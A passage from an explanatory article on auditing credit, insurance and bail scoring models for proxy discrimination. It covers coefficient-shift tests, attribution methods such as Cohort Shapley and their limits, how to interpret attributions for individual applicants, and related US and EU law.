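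However, the test finds nothing on the model that learned from those clerks. The model's rates depend only on district, so the coefficient of district is 1.2 with or without group. The test also finds nothing for the invented lender, despite the gap of 60 points. If a regression includes all the model's inputs in the right form, adding an unused variable can't improve its fit, so $\kappa$ is zero and no coefficient shifts. The auditor should therefore apply the test to the outcomes or decisions from which the model learned, if they are available. According to Huang and Hooker, the US Federal Trade Commission used the same reasoning in 2007 to study whether credit-based insurance scores acted as a proxy for race in models of claims costs.

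#### Quotes from 34 Illinois insurers

Even when a coefficient shifts, the auditor has to judge whether chance could explain it. Huang and Hooker show that the usual standard errors are wrong for this purpose when a fixed formula sets the prices. Those standard errors treat the gap between each price and the regression's prediction as random noise. But a pricing model always returns the same price for the same profile, so the gaps arise because the regression only approximates the model, and they may be larger in some neighborhoods than in others.

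In a single regression, the usual standard error can be too large or too small. For the 34 insurers that Huang and Hooker studied, the corrected standard error for the minority coefficient ranged from 31% smaller than the usual one to 78% larger.

The coefficient-shift test has an additional problem. Standard practice treats the two regressions as independent, but both use the same prices, so a sample that raises one coefficient usually raises the other. The correct variance takes this into account:

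$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi-\hat\phi')=\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi')-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi,\hat\phi').$$

In the Illinois data, including the last term reduced the standard error of the shift by 92% on average and raised the number of insurers with a statistically significant shift from 0 to 34. For example, Farmers Automobile's coefficient shifted by 22.2%, which was about one standard error under the old formula and more than 12 under the new one.

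With so much precision, even trivial shifts are statistically significant, so Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer only if the coefficient's shift was both significant and larger than 10%. Sixteen of the 34 insurers met both conditions. Huang and Hooker chose the 10% threshold themselves, and one flagged insurer had a shift of 10.2%.

The suspected proxy was the average claims cost in each zip code. By the formula above, it shifted because premiums in minority zip codes were higher than the other factors predicted, and because claims costs were correlated with minority share. This doesn't show that any insurer used claims costs as a stand-in for race. Huang and Hooker treated claims costs as a legitimate factor in their other test.

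That test compared premiums directly. After adjustment for claims costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, all 34 insurers charged $34 to $158 more a year in zip codes where most residents were not white. Huang and Hooker would pass an insurer only if the whole confidence interval for this gap lay within a tolerance set in advance, here about $18.50. They would treat an interval that was too wide as insufficient information. This rule is sensible for any audit, because a small sample can otherwise make a large disparity look acceptable.

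The data limit what the study can show about the companies. The quotes are for one standard profile, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with a 2016 Toyota Camry, in 923 zip codes. Huang and Hooker had no information on the race of individual drivers and classified each zip code from census data. The claims costs for each zip code were from 2012 to 2014 and were not broken down by insurer, while the premiums were from 2017. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a definitive audit of any insurer.

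#### How a price responds to the protected variable

Insurance researchers have also borrowed from sensitivity analysis. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, ask how much a price would change if the protected variable increased slightly for everyone, in proportion to its current value. When the price is the expected loss, the sensitivity is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D\,\frac{\partial h(X,D)}{\partial D}\,\middle|\,X=x\right],$$

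where $h$ is the insurer's model of losses, $D$ is the protected variable and $X$ contains the permitted inputs.

Suppose expected claims rise by $10 for each year of a driver's age, and the insurer may not use age. If a driver's other details suggest an average age of 40, the price includes $400 from this guess. Making everyone 1% older would add $4, so the sensitivity is 400. Miao and Pesenti look for the smallest change to the probabilities used in pricing that would reduce this sensitivity to zero.

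The measure suits age better than race, because increasing race by 1% has no meaning. Miao and Pesenti assign a number to each category and spread it into a narrow bell curve, but the numbers are arbitrary. The sensitivity can also be zero when the groups pay very different prices. For example, if repayment depends only on district, a model of the invented lender's losses would not depend on group, so the sensitivity to group would be zero.

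Miao and Pesenti also cite a 2026 paper by Lindholm and coauthors that uses variance to measure proxy discrimination in insurance prices, an approach similar to the variance shares discussed earlier.

### When the attribution is zero but the output still depends on the variable

An attribution compares average outputs, and two groups can have the same average even when their outputs are very different. Suppose a model's output is its only input, $X$, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected variable is $X^2$, so it is either 1 or 4. The average output is zero in both groups, so learning the protected variable doesn't change the average output, whether we learn it before or after $X$. Its attribution is therefore zero for everyone. But $X$ determines the protected variable, and we can tell the size of the output from the protected variable, though not its sign.

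The same thing happens for any $X$ whose distribution is symmetric about zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X^2]=0.$$

This matters when someone applies a cutoff to the scores. If a lender approves everyone with a score above 1.2, it approves half of the people whose protected variable is 4 and nobody whose protected variable is 1. An auditor who explained the approvals instead of the scores would find the influence.

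Some of the other checks also fail here. Regressing the output on the protected variable gives a coefficient of zero. Relative feature importance with squared error doesn't drop either. It is 5 for $X$ whether the auditor draws new values from everyone or only from people with the same $X^2$. König and colleagues warn that a zero result can miss this kind of dependence, which affects the spread of the values but not their average.

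Obscuring the inputs does reveal the dependence, because it compares whole distributions. It would replace −1 and −2 with −1.5, and 1 and 2 with 1.5, which changes every output. For rankings produced by a secret formula, Ferrara proposes first removing the part of both the ranking and the protected variable that the recorded factors explain, allowing for curved relationships. The method then uses distance correlation, which can detect relationships that ordinary correlation misses, to measure any remaining association. A simpler precaution is to repeat the attribution for several cutoffs, or at least to plot the outputs for each group.

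### When retraining changes the ranking

Audits often report which variable is most important, but training the same model again can change the answer. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated inputs cannot have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it agrees with the importance values of each trained model.
- Stable: it is the same for every trained model.
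- Complete: it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

The theorem assumes that, for any two inputs in a correlated set, some trained model ranks the first above the second and another ranks them the other way round. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable therefore conflicts with at least one model's own ranking.

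Caraker and colleagues also describe when such pairs of models exist. The two inputs must be correlated and play interchangeable roles in the data, the training method must involve randomness, and neither the method nor the type of model may favor one input over the other. Each input then ranks above the other half the time. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had some unstable rankings.

Inputs with different effects are easier to rank. In one experiment with a correlation of 0.7, a difference of 0.2 between the two effects was enough to stop the ranking from changing. The results for a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference are inconsistent. The order changed 48% of the time in one table and never changed in another. The theorem does not depend on these experiments, but an auditor should not rely on them to decide when a ranking is safe.

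The paper shows that if a proxy for race and an ordinary input are correlated and about equally important, a fairness audit of one trained model is as likely to rank the proxy higher as lower. Here the proxy is an input to the model, and the argument relies on swapping the two inputs in a trained model to get another model that is just as good. Swapping race with district would produce a model that uses race, which the lender could not have trained. The result therefore does not directly apply to an attribution to an excluded variable.

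Conditional attributions can be much more stable than interventional ones when a model is retrained. Suppose the invented lender's file contains both district and an identical postcode. One training run might produce a model that uses district, and another a model that uses postcode. The interventional attribution would move entirely from district to postcode. But both models make the same decisions, so the conditional attribution to group for a refused southerner in group B is −0.10 for both. More generally, if retraining changes nobody's output by more than one percentage point, no cohort average changes by more than one point, and no attribution changes by more than two.

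Retraining can still matter when it changes the decisions. Suppose that income predicts repayment exactly as well as district but is unrelated to both group and district, and that the model may use only one of them. The influence of group would again be −0.15 if the model used district, but zero if it used income. Both models would be equally accurate, but only the one using district would produce a gap in approval rates.

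Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties between inputs. This helps show what a type of model tends to rely on. But an audit of a model in use should examine that model, because it makes the decisions applicants receive. Retraining could still show the lender whether an equally accurate model with a smaller gap was available.

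### What each method needs

All of these methods require the protected variable, or an estimate whose errors will affect the result.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | What zero means |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | Recorded outputs and predictors | Learning group does not change the expected output, on average over the orders. The output may still depend on group. |
| Obscuring inputs, counting changed outputs (Adler and colleagues) | The inputs and a way to run the model | Removing what each input reveals about group changes no outputs. Combinations of inputs may still reveal group. |
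| Obscuring inputs, measuring accuracy (Adler and colleagues) | The same, plus actual outcomes | Removing that information does not reduce accuracy. Many decisions may still change. |
| Relative feature importance (König and colleagues) | The inputs, a way to run the model, and outcomes or recorded outputs | For group itself, nothing more than that the model does not use it. For the drop in another input's importance, no detectable contribution from its link with group. |
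| Proxy-use analysis (Datta and colleagues) | The model's code and its inputs | For the number of components flagged, that none exceeds both thresholds. |
| Guessing group from explanations (Ferrara) | The inputs and a way to run the model | For accuracy above chance, that the second model cannot tell the groups apart from the explanations. |
| Regression coefficient of group | Recorded outputs and the chosen factors | No average difference between groups after a linear adjustment for those factors. |
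| Coefficient shift (Huang and Hooker) | Recorded outputs or outcomes, the suspected proxy and accepted factors | Group adds nothing to the regression, or is unrelated to the suspected proxy once the other factors are known. |
| Price sensitivity (Miao and Pesenti) | A model of losses that includes the protected variable | A small proportional change in the protected variable would not change the price. Prices may still differ between groups. |

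## What the number says about one loan or bail decision

Cohort Shapley gives every person in the file their own attribution, and a refused applicant may want to know what theirs means. The abstract of Mase and colleagues' 2021 paper describes it as the extent to which people were "adversely or beneficially affected by their value of a protected attribute", but that description does not fit the invented lender.

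### Equal treatment, opposite attributions

The lender refused two southerners, one from each group, because of where they live. Yet the attribution to group is −0.15 for the applicant in group B and +0.15 for the applicant in group A. The lender treated both the same way, so this gap can't reflect a difference in treatment. A northerner in group B also has an attribution of −0.15 but got the loan, so a negative number does not show that the lender harmed the applicant.

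The number can't be read as a share of the decision, because dividing it by the output's distance from average can give a negative result. For the southerner in group B, the number is −0.15 and the output is 0.50 below average. Dividing the two gives 30%, but this doesn't mean that group explains 30% of the refusal. The same division for the southerner in group A gives −30%.

The −0.15 also doesn't mean there is a 15% chance that group caused the refusal. The lender that approves only group A decides every application by group, but the attribution to group for a southerner in group B is only −0.35.

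The body of the paper supports a more modest reading than its abstract does. Mase and colleagues distinguish their method, which conceals a person's values and then reveals them, from methods that change those values. The −0.15 is therefore an average change in an auditor's estimate of the output when the auditor learns the applicant's group. It does not measure how the lender treated the applicant.

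The number also depends on who else applied. Suppose the ten northerners in group B had not applied. The overall approval rate would be 40 out of 90, or 44%, and the rate in group B would be zero. The refused southerner's attribution to group would change from −0.15 to −0.22, even though the applicant and the lender's rule were the same.

### Why the attribution is poor advice

An applicant who wants a loan needs to know what to change. Changing group would not help, even if it were possible, because the lender's form has no box for it. Moving to the north would help, and the interventional value function reflects this by giving −0.50 to district and zero to group.

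The problem also arises with characteristics that people can change. In the earlier example, the model's output is $X_1$, and the unused variable $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with it. If the output is a default score, the applicant wants to lower it. For someone with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$, the conditional attributions are 0.2 for $X_1$ and 0.8 for $X_2$. An applicant who started with the larger attribution would reduce $X_2$ to its average, which would not change the score. Reducing $X_1$ to its average would lower the score by 1.

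Chen and colleagues tested this on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to predict whether borrowers would default. Its inputs included the amount requested and the number of open bank accounts. For each hypothetical applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, once with the interventional value function and once with the conditional one. Following each ranking, they then set up to ten inputs to their averages, one at a time. After each change they measured the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its inputs.

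The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than the conditional ranking did. No other ranking could have done better, because this model is linear on the log-odds scale, where an input's interventional attribution is exactly the amount by which setting it to its average would lower the output. Ranking by interventional attribution therefore picks the most effective change at every step. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment is still useful because it shows that, on real loan data, following the conditional ranking can reduce the predicted risk by much less.

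The number is less informative about what real applicants should do. The data cover only loans that the site issued, so they leave out rejected applicants, who most need the advice. One recorded characteristic is age, which nobody can change to match the average. Changes that people can make often lead to others, as when a better-paid job requires a move. Applicants can also lower their predicted risk without becoming more likely to repay.

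### Would the decision have differed in the other group?

Some applicants will care more about whether their group caused the refusal than about what to change. Mase and colleagues draw on a distinction between two kinds of question, which the statistician Paul Holland discussed in 1988 and which goes back at least to John Stuart Mill in 1843. We can ask about the effects of a given cause, such as how much a drug lowers blood pressure on average, or we can ask what caused something that has already happened, such as a refused loan. They treat explaining a past decision as the second kind.

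They add that when the model is fully known, we know for certain what it would have decided for any set of inputs. The remaining disagreement is over how to define importance, which they call "essentially a philosophical" matter. But knowing the model's decision for every set of inputs doesn't tell us the effect of group, because group is not an input. To know what the invented lender would have decided if a southerner had belonged to group A, we would have to know where that person would have lived.

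#### From group rates to one person

Even very good evidence about groups doesn't fully settle whether group affected the decision about one applicant. If group influences where applicants live and nothing else links the two, the table can be read like the results of an experiment. Any applicant would have had an 80% chance of approval in group A and a 20% chance in group B, so the average effect of group is 60 percentage points.

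Now take one refused member of group B. Imagine everyone's decision in both groups: 80% of people would be approved in group A, and 80% would be refused in group B. These two sets of people must overlap by at least 60% of the population and can overlap by at most 80%. Among those refused in group B, the share who would have been approved in group A is therefore

$$\frac{0.6}{0.8}=75\%\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{0.8}{0.8}=100\%.$$

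A smaller gap gives a much wider range. With approval rates of 60% and 40%, the same calculation gives 33% to 100%. A range that starts at 75% would meet the usual civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", but one that starts at 33% would not.

But all this assumes that nothing else links group and district. If a shared cause, such as the parents' birthplace, explains the whole link, the answer is 0%. The table and the attribution of −0.15 are the same in both cases.

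#### Whether race can be a cause

An older objection is to asking the question at all. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Holland argued that something can be a cause only if the same person could have been exposed to an alternative. By this standard, a drug can be a cause but race and sex cannot. The slogan for this view is "no causation without manipulation". A person of another race from birth might have had different parents, a different childhood and different neighbors, so it is unclear in what sense they would still be the applicant the lender refused.

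One reply, from Greiner and Rubin's *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), is to replace race with the race that a decision-maker perceives, which an experimenter can change. Researchers do this when they send employers matching résumés under different names. The approach suits open discrimination by a loan officer. But for a model that never receives race, it always gives an effect of zero, so it misses redlining just as the interventional attribution does.

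Sen and Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), treat race as a collection of elements, including skin color, dialect and neighborhood, some of which can change. Of these, only neighborhood affects the invented lender's decisions. Moving the southerner in group B to the north would reverse the decision, but the same move would also reverse it for a southerner in group A. The reversal therefore counts as an effect of group only if neighborhood is part of what group membership means in that city.

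Others reject Holland's rule, including Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams. He holds that a model of how the other variables would respond is enough to define an effect. The moon, for example, causes tides although nobody can move it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a different difficulty in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). They argue that many of the social facts that causal diagrams treat as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category. If the same is true of race, we cannot coherently change an applicant's race while keeping the rest of their social position the same.

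These positions give different answers for the refused southerner in group B:

| What we imagine changing | Result |
|---|---|
| The group on the applicant's record | Still refused |
| The group that the lender perceives | Still refused, because the lender perceives none |
| The district | Approved |
| Group from birth, if only group links people to districts | 75% to 100% chance of approval |
| Group from birth, if a shared cause explains the link | Still refused |

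None of them gives a 15-point change. The attribution concerns only what an auditor learns, so it doesn't require settling whether race is a cause, but it also can't be used to answer the applicant's question.

### Loans: can an unused variable be a stated reason?

American lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this duty, requires a lender that uses a scoring system to give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored in the system". The invented lender scores only district, so its notice should name the applicant's area of residence. The notice must not name group, regardless of how much attribution it receives.

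If an employee makes the decision, the reasons the lender gives must come from the parts of the record that the employee reviewed. If the lender combines a score with an employee's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed. A protected variable could be a true reason at the human stage, but a lender that gave it as a reason would be admitting to illegal discrimination.

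The commentary gives two example methods for selecting the reasons and lets lenders use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In the first, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a linear scorecard, the shortfall on a factor is the size of its interventional attribution. The second method instead uses the average for applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing minimum.

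Conditional attributions may not qualify, even if the lender applies them only to factors it scored. Suppose the default score above gave $X_2$ a weight of 0.1 instead of zero. For the same applicant, $X_1$ would contribute 1 point and $X_2$ only 0.2. The conditional attributions would be 0.24 for $X_1$ and 0.96 for $X_2$, so the notice would give $X_2$ as the main reason even though it contributed less to the score.

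An applicant may learn very little from a notice that follows the rules. According to the CFPB commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The refused southerner would learn that location mattered, but only an audit of many applicants would reveal that the same rule refuses 80% of group B.

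These requirements remained in place after the changes of 2025 and 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notice requirement among the parts of the regulation that the April 2026 rule did not change. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its 2022 circular on how the requirement applies to complex algorithms (CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*), so lenders with complex models have less official guidance on meeting the same duty.

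#### The European right to an explanation

European data protection law leads to a similar result. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer must be given an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025).

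According to the judgment quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the customer can ask for "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. Both point toward an explanation based on the variables the model used, because an unused variable was not part of the procedure applied and changing it would not have changed the result.

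This right can apply even when a separate company produces the score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A customer who suspects redlining might learn from the explanation that location affected the decision, but would still need data on other people to show that location disadvantages an ethnic group.

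### Loans: what a discrimination claim needs

Whether such data would help an American applicant depends on the type of loan and where the applicant lives. Under the April 2026 rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favoring or disadvantaging people, according to the new commentary as quoted by NCLC. An attribution isn't evidence of intention, because it is −0.15 whether the invented lender chose district to keep out group B or because its only branch is in the north. To show intention, an applicant would have to find the lender's emails or the documents from when it designed its lending rule.

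The legal basis for the change is disputed. The CFPB argues in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the Act lacks the effects wording that led the Supreme Court to accept disparate-impact claims under other laws. It notes that the old regulation relied on congressional reports instead of the text, and that the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows such claims. NCLC replies that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, and that the Supreme Court approved disparate-impact claims under similar wording in *Griggs*. Besides the suit in Massachusetts, the National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule.

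Other federal agencies have made similar changes. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026. A presidential order of April 2025 had made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the new rule will therefore matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. State laws may also cover those loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and reports that Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May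 2026.

Where disparate impact still counts, the main evidence about the invented lender would be its 80% and 20% approval rates and its reasons for using district. One applicant's attribution adds no evidence, because the auditor calculates it from the same rates.

### Bail: what a judge or defense lawyer can infer

A judge who already has a defendant's COMPAS score doesn't need to predict it. The average attribution of +0.067 to race for Black defendants describes how race contributes to predicting the medium-or-high label from a few recorded facts. It doesn't mean that COMPAS added 6.7 points to a defendant's risk because of race, and a judge should not subtract it. The audit lacked some of the score's inputs, and race also helped to predict new arrests. A judge who adjusted scores by race would also be using the protected variable directly.

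The attribution for the residual looks more useful to the defense because it concerns the score's mistakes, but nobody can calculate a new defendant's residual at a bail hearing because the outcome hasn't happened yet. The lawyer would have to look up past defendants with the same recorded characteristics and assume that the client resembles them. The published figures come from people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and the interval for a single defendant can be wide.

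#### *State v. Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far group data can count against one person. Eric Loomis argued that the trial court violated his right to due process by using a COMPAS score. He objected that the formula was secret, that the score reflected information about groups instead of an individual assessment, and that it took sex into account.

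The court upheld his sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in a decision. The report that contains the score must carry written warnings, including that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it rates minority offenders as too risky. The court accepted the use of sex, reasoning that it improved accuracy.

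The warning about groups applies even more strongly to an attribution. A COMPAS score at least uses the defendant's own answers and record, while a cohort attribution is calculated from averages of other people's scores. A defense lawyer could cite the COMPAS audit to support the warning about minority offenders, but the audit would not show that the client's score is wrong.

For that, the lawyer would do better to check the client's questionnaire and criminal record for mistakes, and to ask whether anyone has tested the tool on local defendants. In Broward County, ProPublica found that women rated high risk reoffended less often than men with the same rating. For a woman there with a high score, that finding is easier to explain to a judge than an attribution, though it is still about other women.

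#### From score to detention

Judges can also depart from the score. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied a 2011 Kentucky law that required risk assessment before trial. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the judges drifted back toward their old habits. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found in early data from a randomized trial in Wisconsin that giving a judge the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions.

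Suppose judges consider only the label, and detain 60% of defendants with a medium or high label and 40% of the rest. The label then changes the chance of detention by 20 percentage points. An attribution to race of +0.067 for the label becomes 0.2 × 0.067, or about +0.013, for detention.

Judges see the defendant and other information besides the score, so the effect of race on detention could be larger or smaller than this number. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for moderate-risk defendants who were Black than for similar White defendants. An audit of the score alone would miss this difference. To study detention, an auditor would need to collect the judges' decisions and explain those instead of the score.

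### New methods for single decisions

Two recent papers try to identify proxy discrimination in one decision at a time. Both depend on information that the auditor has to supply.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, starts by sorting a model's inputs into merit features and proxies for protected characteristics. The method sets the proxies to the values of the privileged group, leaves the merit features alone and runs the model again. For a person with features $x$ and score $s(x)$, the measured bias is

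$$\Delta(x)=s(x)-s(x_{P\to0}),$$

where $x_{P\to0}$ is the same person with the proxies reset. The method flags the decision if the change in score would reverse it.

This method flags all 50 refusals by the invented lender, including the ten in group A, if an auditor lists district as a proxy, and none if the auditor lists it as a merit feature. The result for each applicant correctly shows whether the lender would have approved that person in the north, but whether it shows discrimination depends on the auditor's list. Barach acknowledges that the method misses proxies that aren't on the list, and that some merit features still carry information about protected groups.

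Barach argues for a privileged baseline because measuring from the average can give someone a nonzero bias even when the model used no protected information, which "conflates group membership with biased treatment". The same concern applies to cohort Shapley. The two refused southerners had attributions of −0.15 and +0.15, so someone who read these as measures of treatment would conclude that the model treated them in opposite ways, even though both were refused.

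Barach also tested whether the protected features' share of a decision's total attribution could identify the decisions that would flip. On census income data, the share scored 0.265, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because it ignores how close a person is to the cutoff. Someone far below the cutoff can have a large share even though their decision would not change. The size of $\Delta$ scored 0.963, but $\Delta$ and the flip were bound to be closely related because the auditor computes both from the same two model scores.

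The method requires running the model twice per person, which an outside auditor of COMPAS could not do. It also assumes that changing only the proxies produces a realistic person. Critics of the interventional value function dispute the same assumption.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use logic instead of averages. They look for a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the decision. For a refused southerner, this set contains only "lives in the south". They call the set a factor of proxy discrimination if it leaves out the protected variable but every real person with those features has the same protected value.

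Sonna and Grastien give the example of Yahya, a man whom a model trained on German credit data rates as a good risk. The explanation for his rating includes that he is single and wants to buy a car. No single woman in the data was borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men, and they conclude that Yahya benefited from his gender. But single women do buy cars, so this conclusion depends on treating a gap in one dataset as a fact about the world.

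The requirement that everyone share the same protected value is also very strict. Ten of the 50 people who live in the south of the invented city belong to group A, so the explanation "lives in the south" passes the test, and the lender is not flagged. It would pass even if only one southerner belonged to group A. Unlike Cohort Shapley, which registers partial segregation, this test detects only proxies that reveal a person's group with certainty.

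Sonna and Grastien prove that in the extreme case, where the known facts about a population allow a perfect proxy, one can construct two models that agree on every real person although only one uses the protected variable. In the completely segregated city, the lender that refuses the south and the lender that refuses group B are such a pair.

The paper also proposes judging fairness by whether people with equal aptitude receive equal treatment. This requires a mapping that pairs each set of qualifications in one group with an equivalent set in the other. For the invented lender, the mapping might treat a member of group B in the south as equal to a member of group A in the north. The paper assumes that a one-to-one mapping exists, but an auditor can't derive it from a file of loan decisions, and the lender would probably contest any mapping the auditor proposed.

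The legal framework in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) separates a model's capacity to discriminate by proxy from its actual use of a proxy, which is a helpful distinction for individual cases. An attribution to group is evidence of how much information the decisions carry about group. But showing that a proxy decided one person's application requires the model, or at least a reliable account of its rule.

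### Writing about one applicant

An auditor could defend this sentence about a refused southerner in group B:

> Among these 100 applicants, learning that this person belongs to group B lowers the expected approval rate from 50% to 20% if we know nothing else about the person. If we already know the person's district, learning the group does not change the expected rate. The average of these two changes is −15 percentage points.

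It names the comparison population and the other predictor, and gives both values behind the average. These three sentences would be wrong:

- "The lender reduced this applicant's chances by 15 points for belonging to group B." The lender did not know the applicant's group, and it refused every southerner in group A as well.
- "This applicant would have been 15 points more likely to get the loan as a member of group A." With the same address, the lender would still have refused. With a different life history the answer depends on why the groups live where they do, which the file does not record.
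- "The lender did not discriminate against this applicant, because group makes no difference once we know the district." That follows only if the lender can justify refusing everyone in the south.
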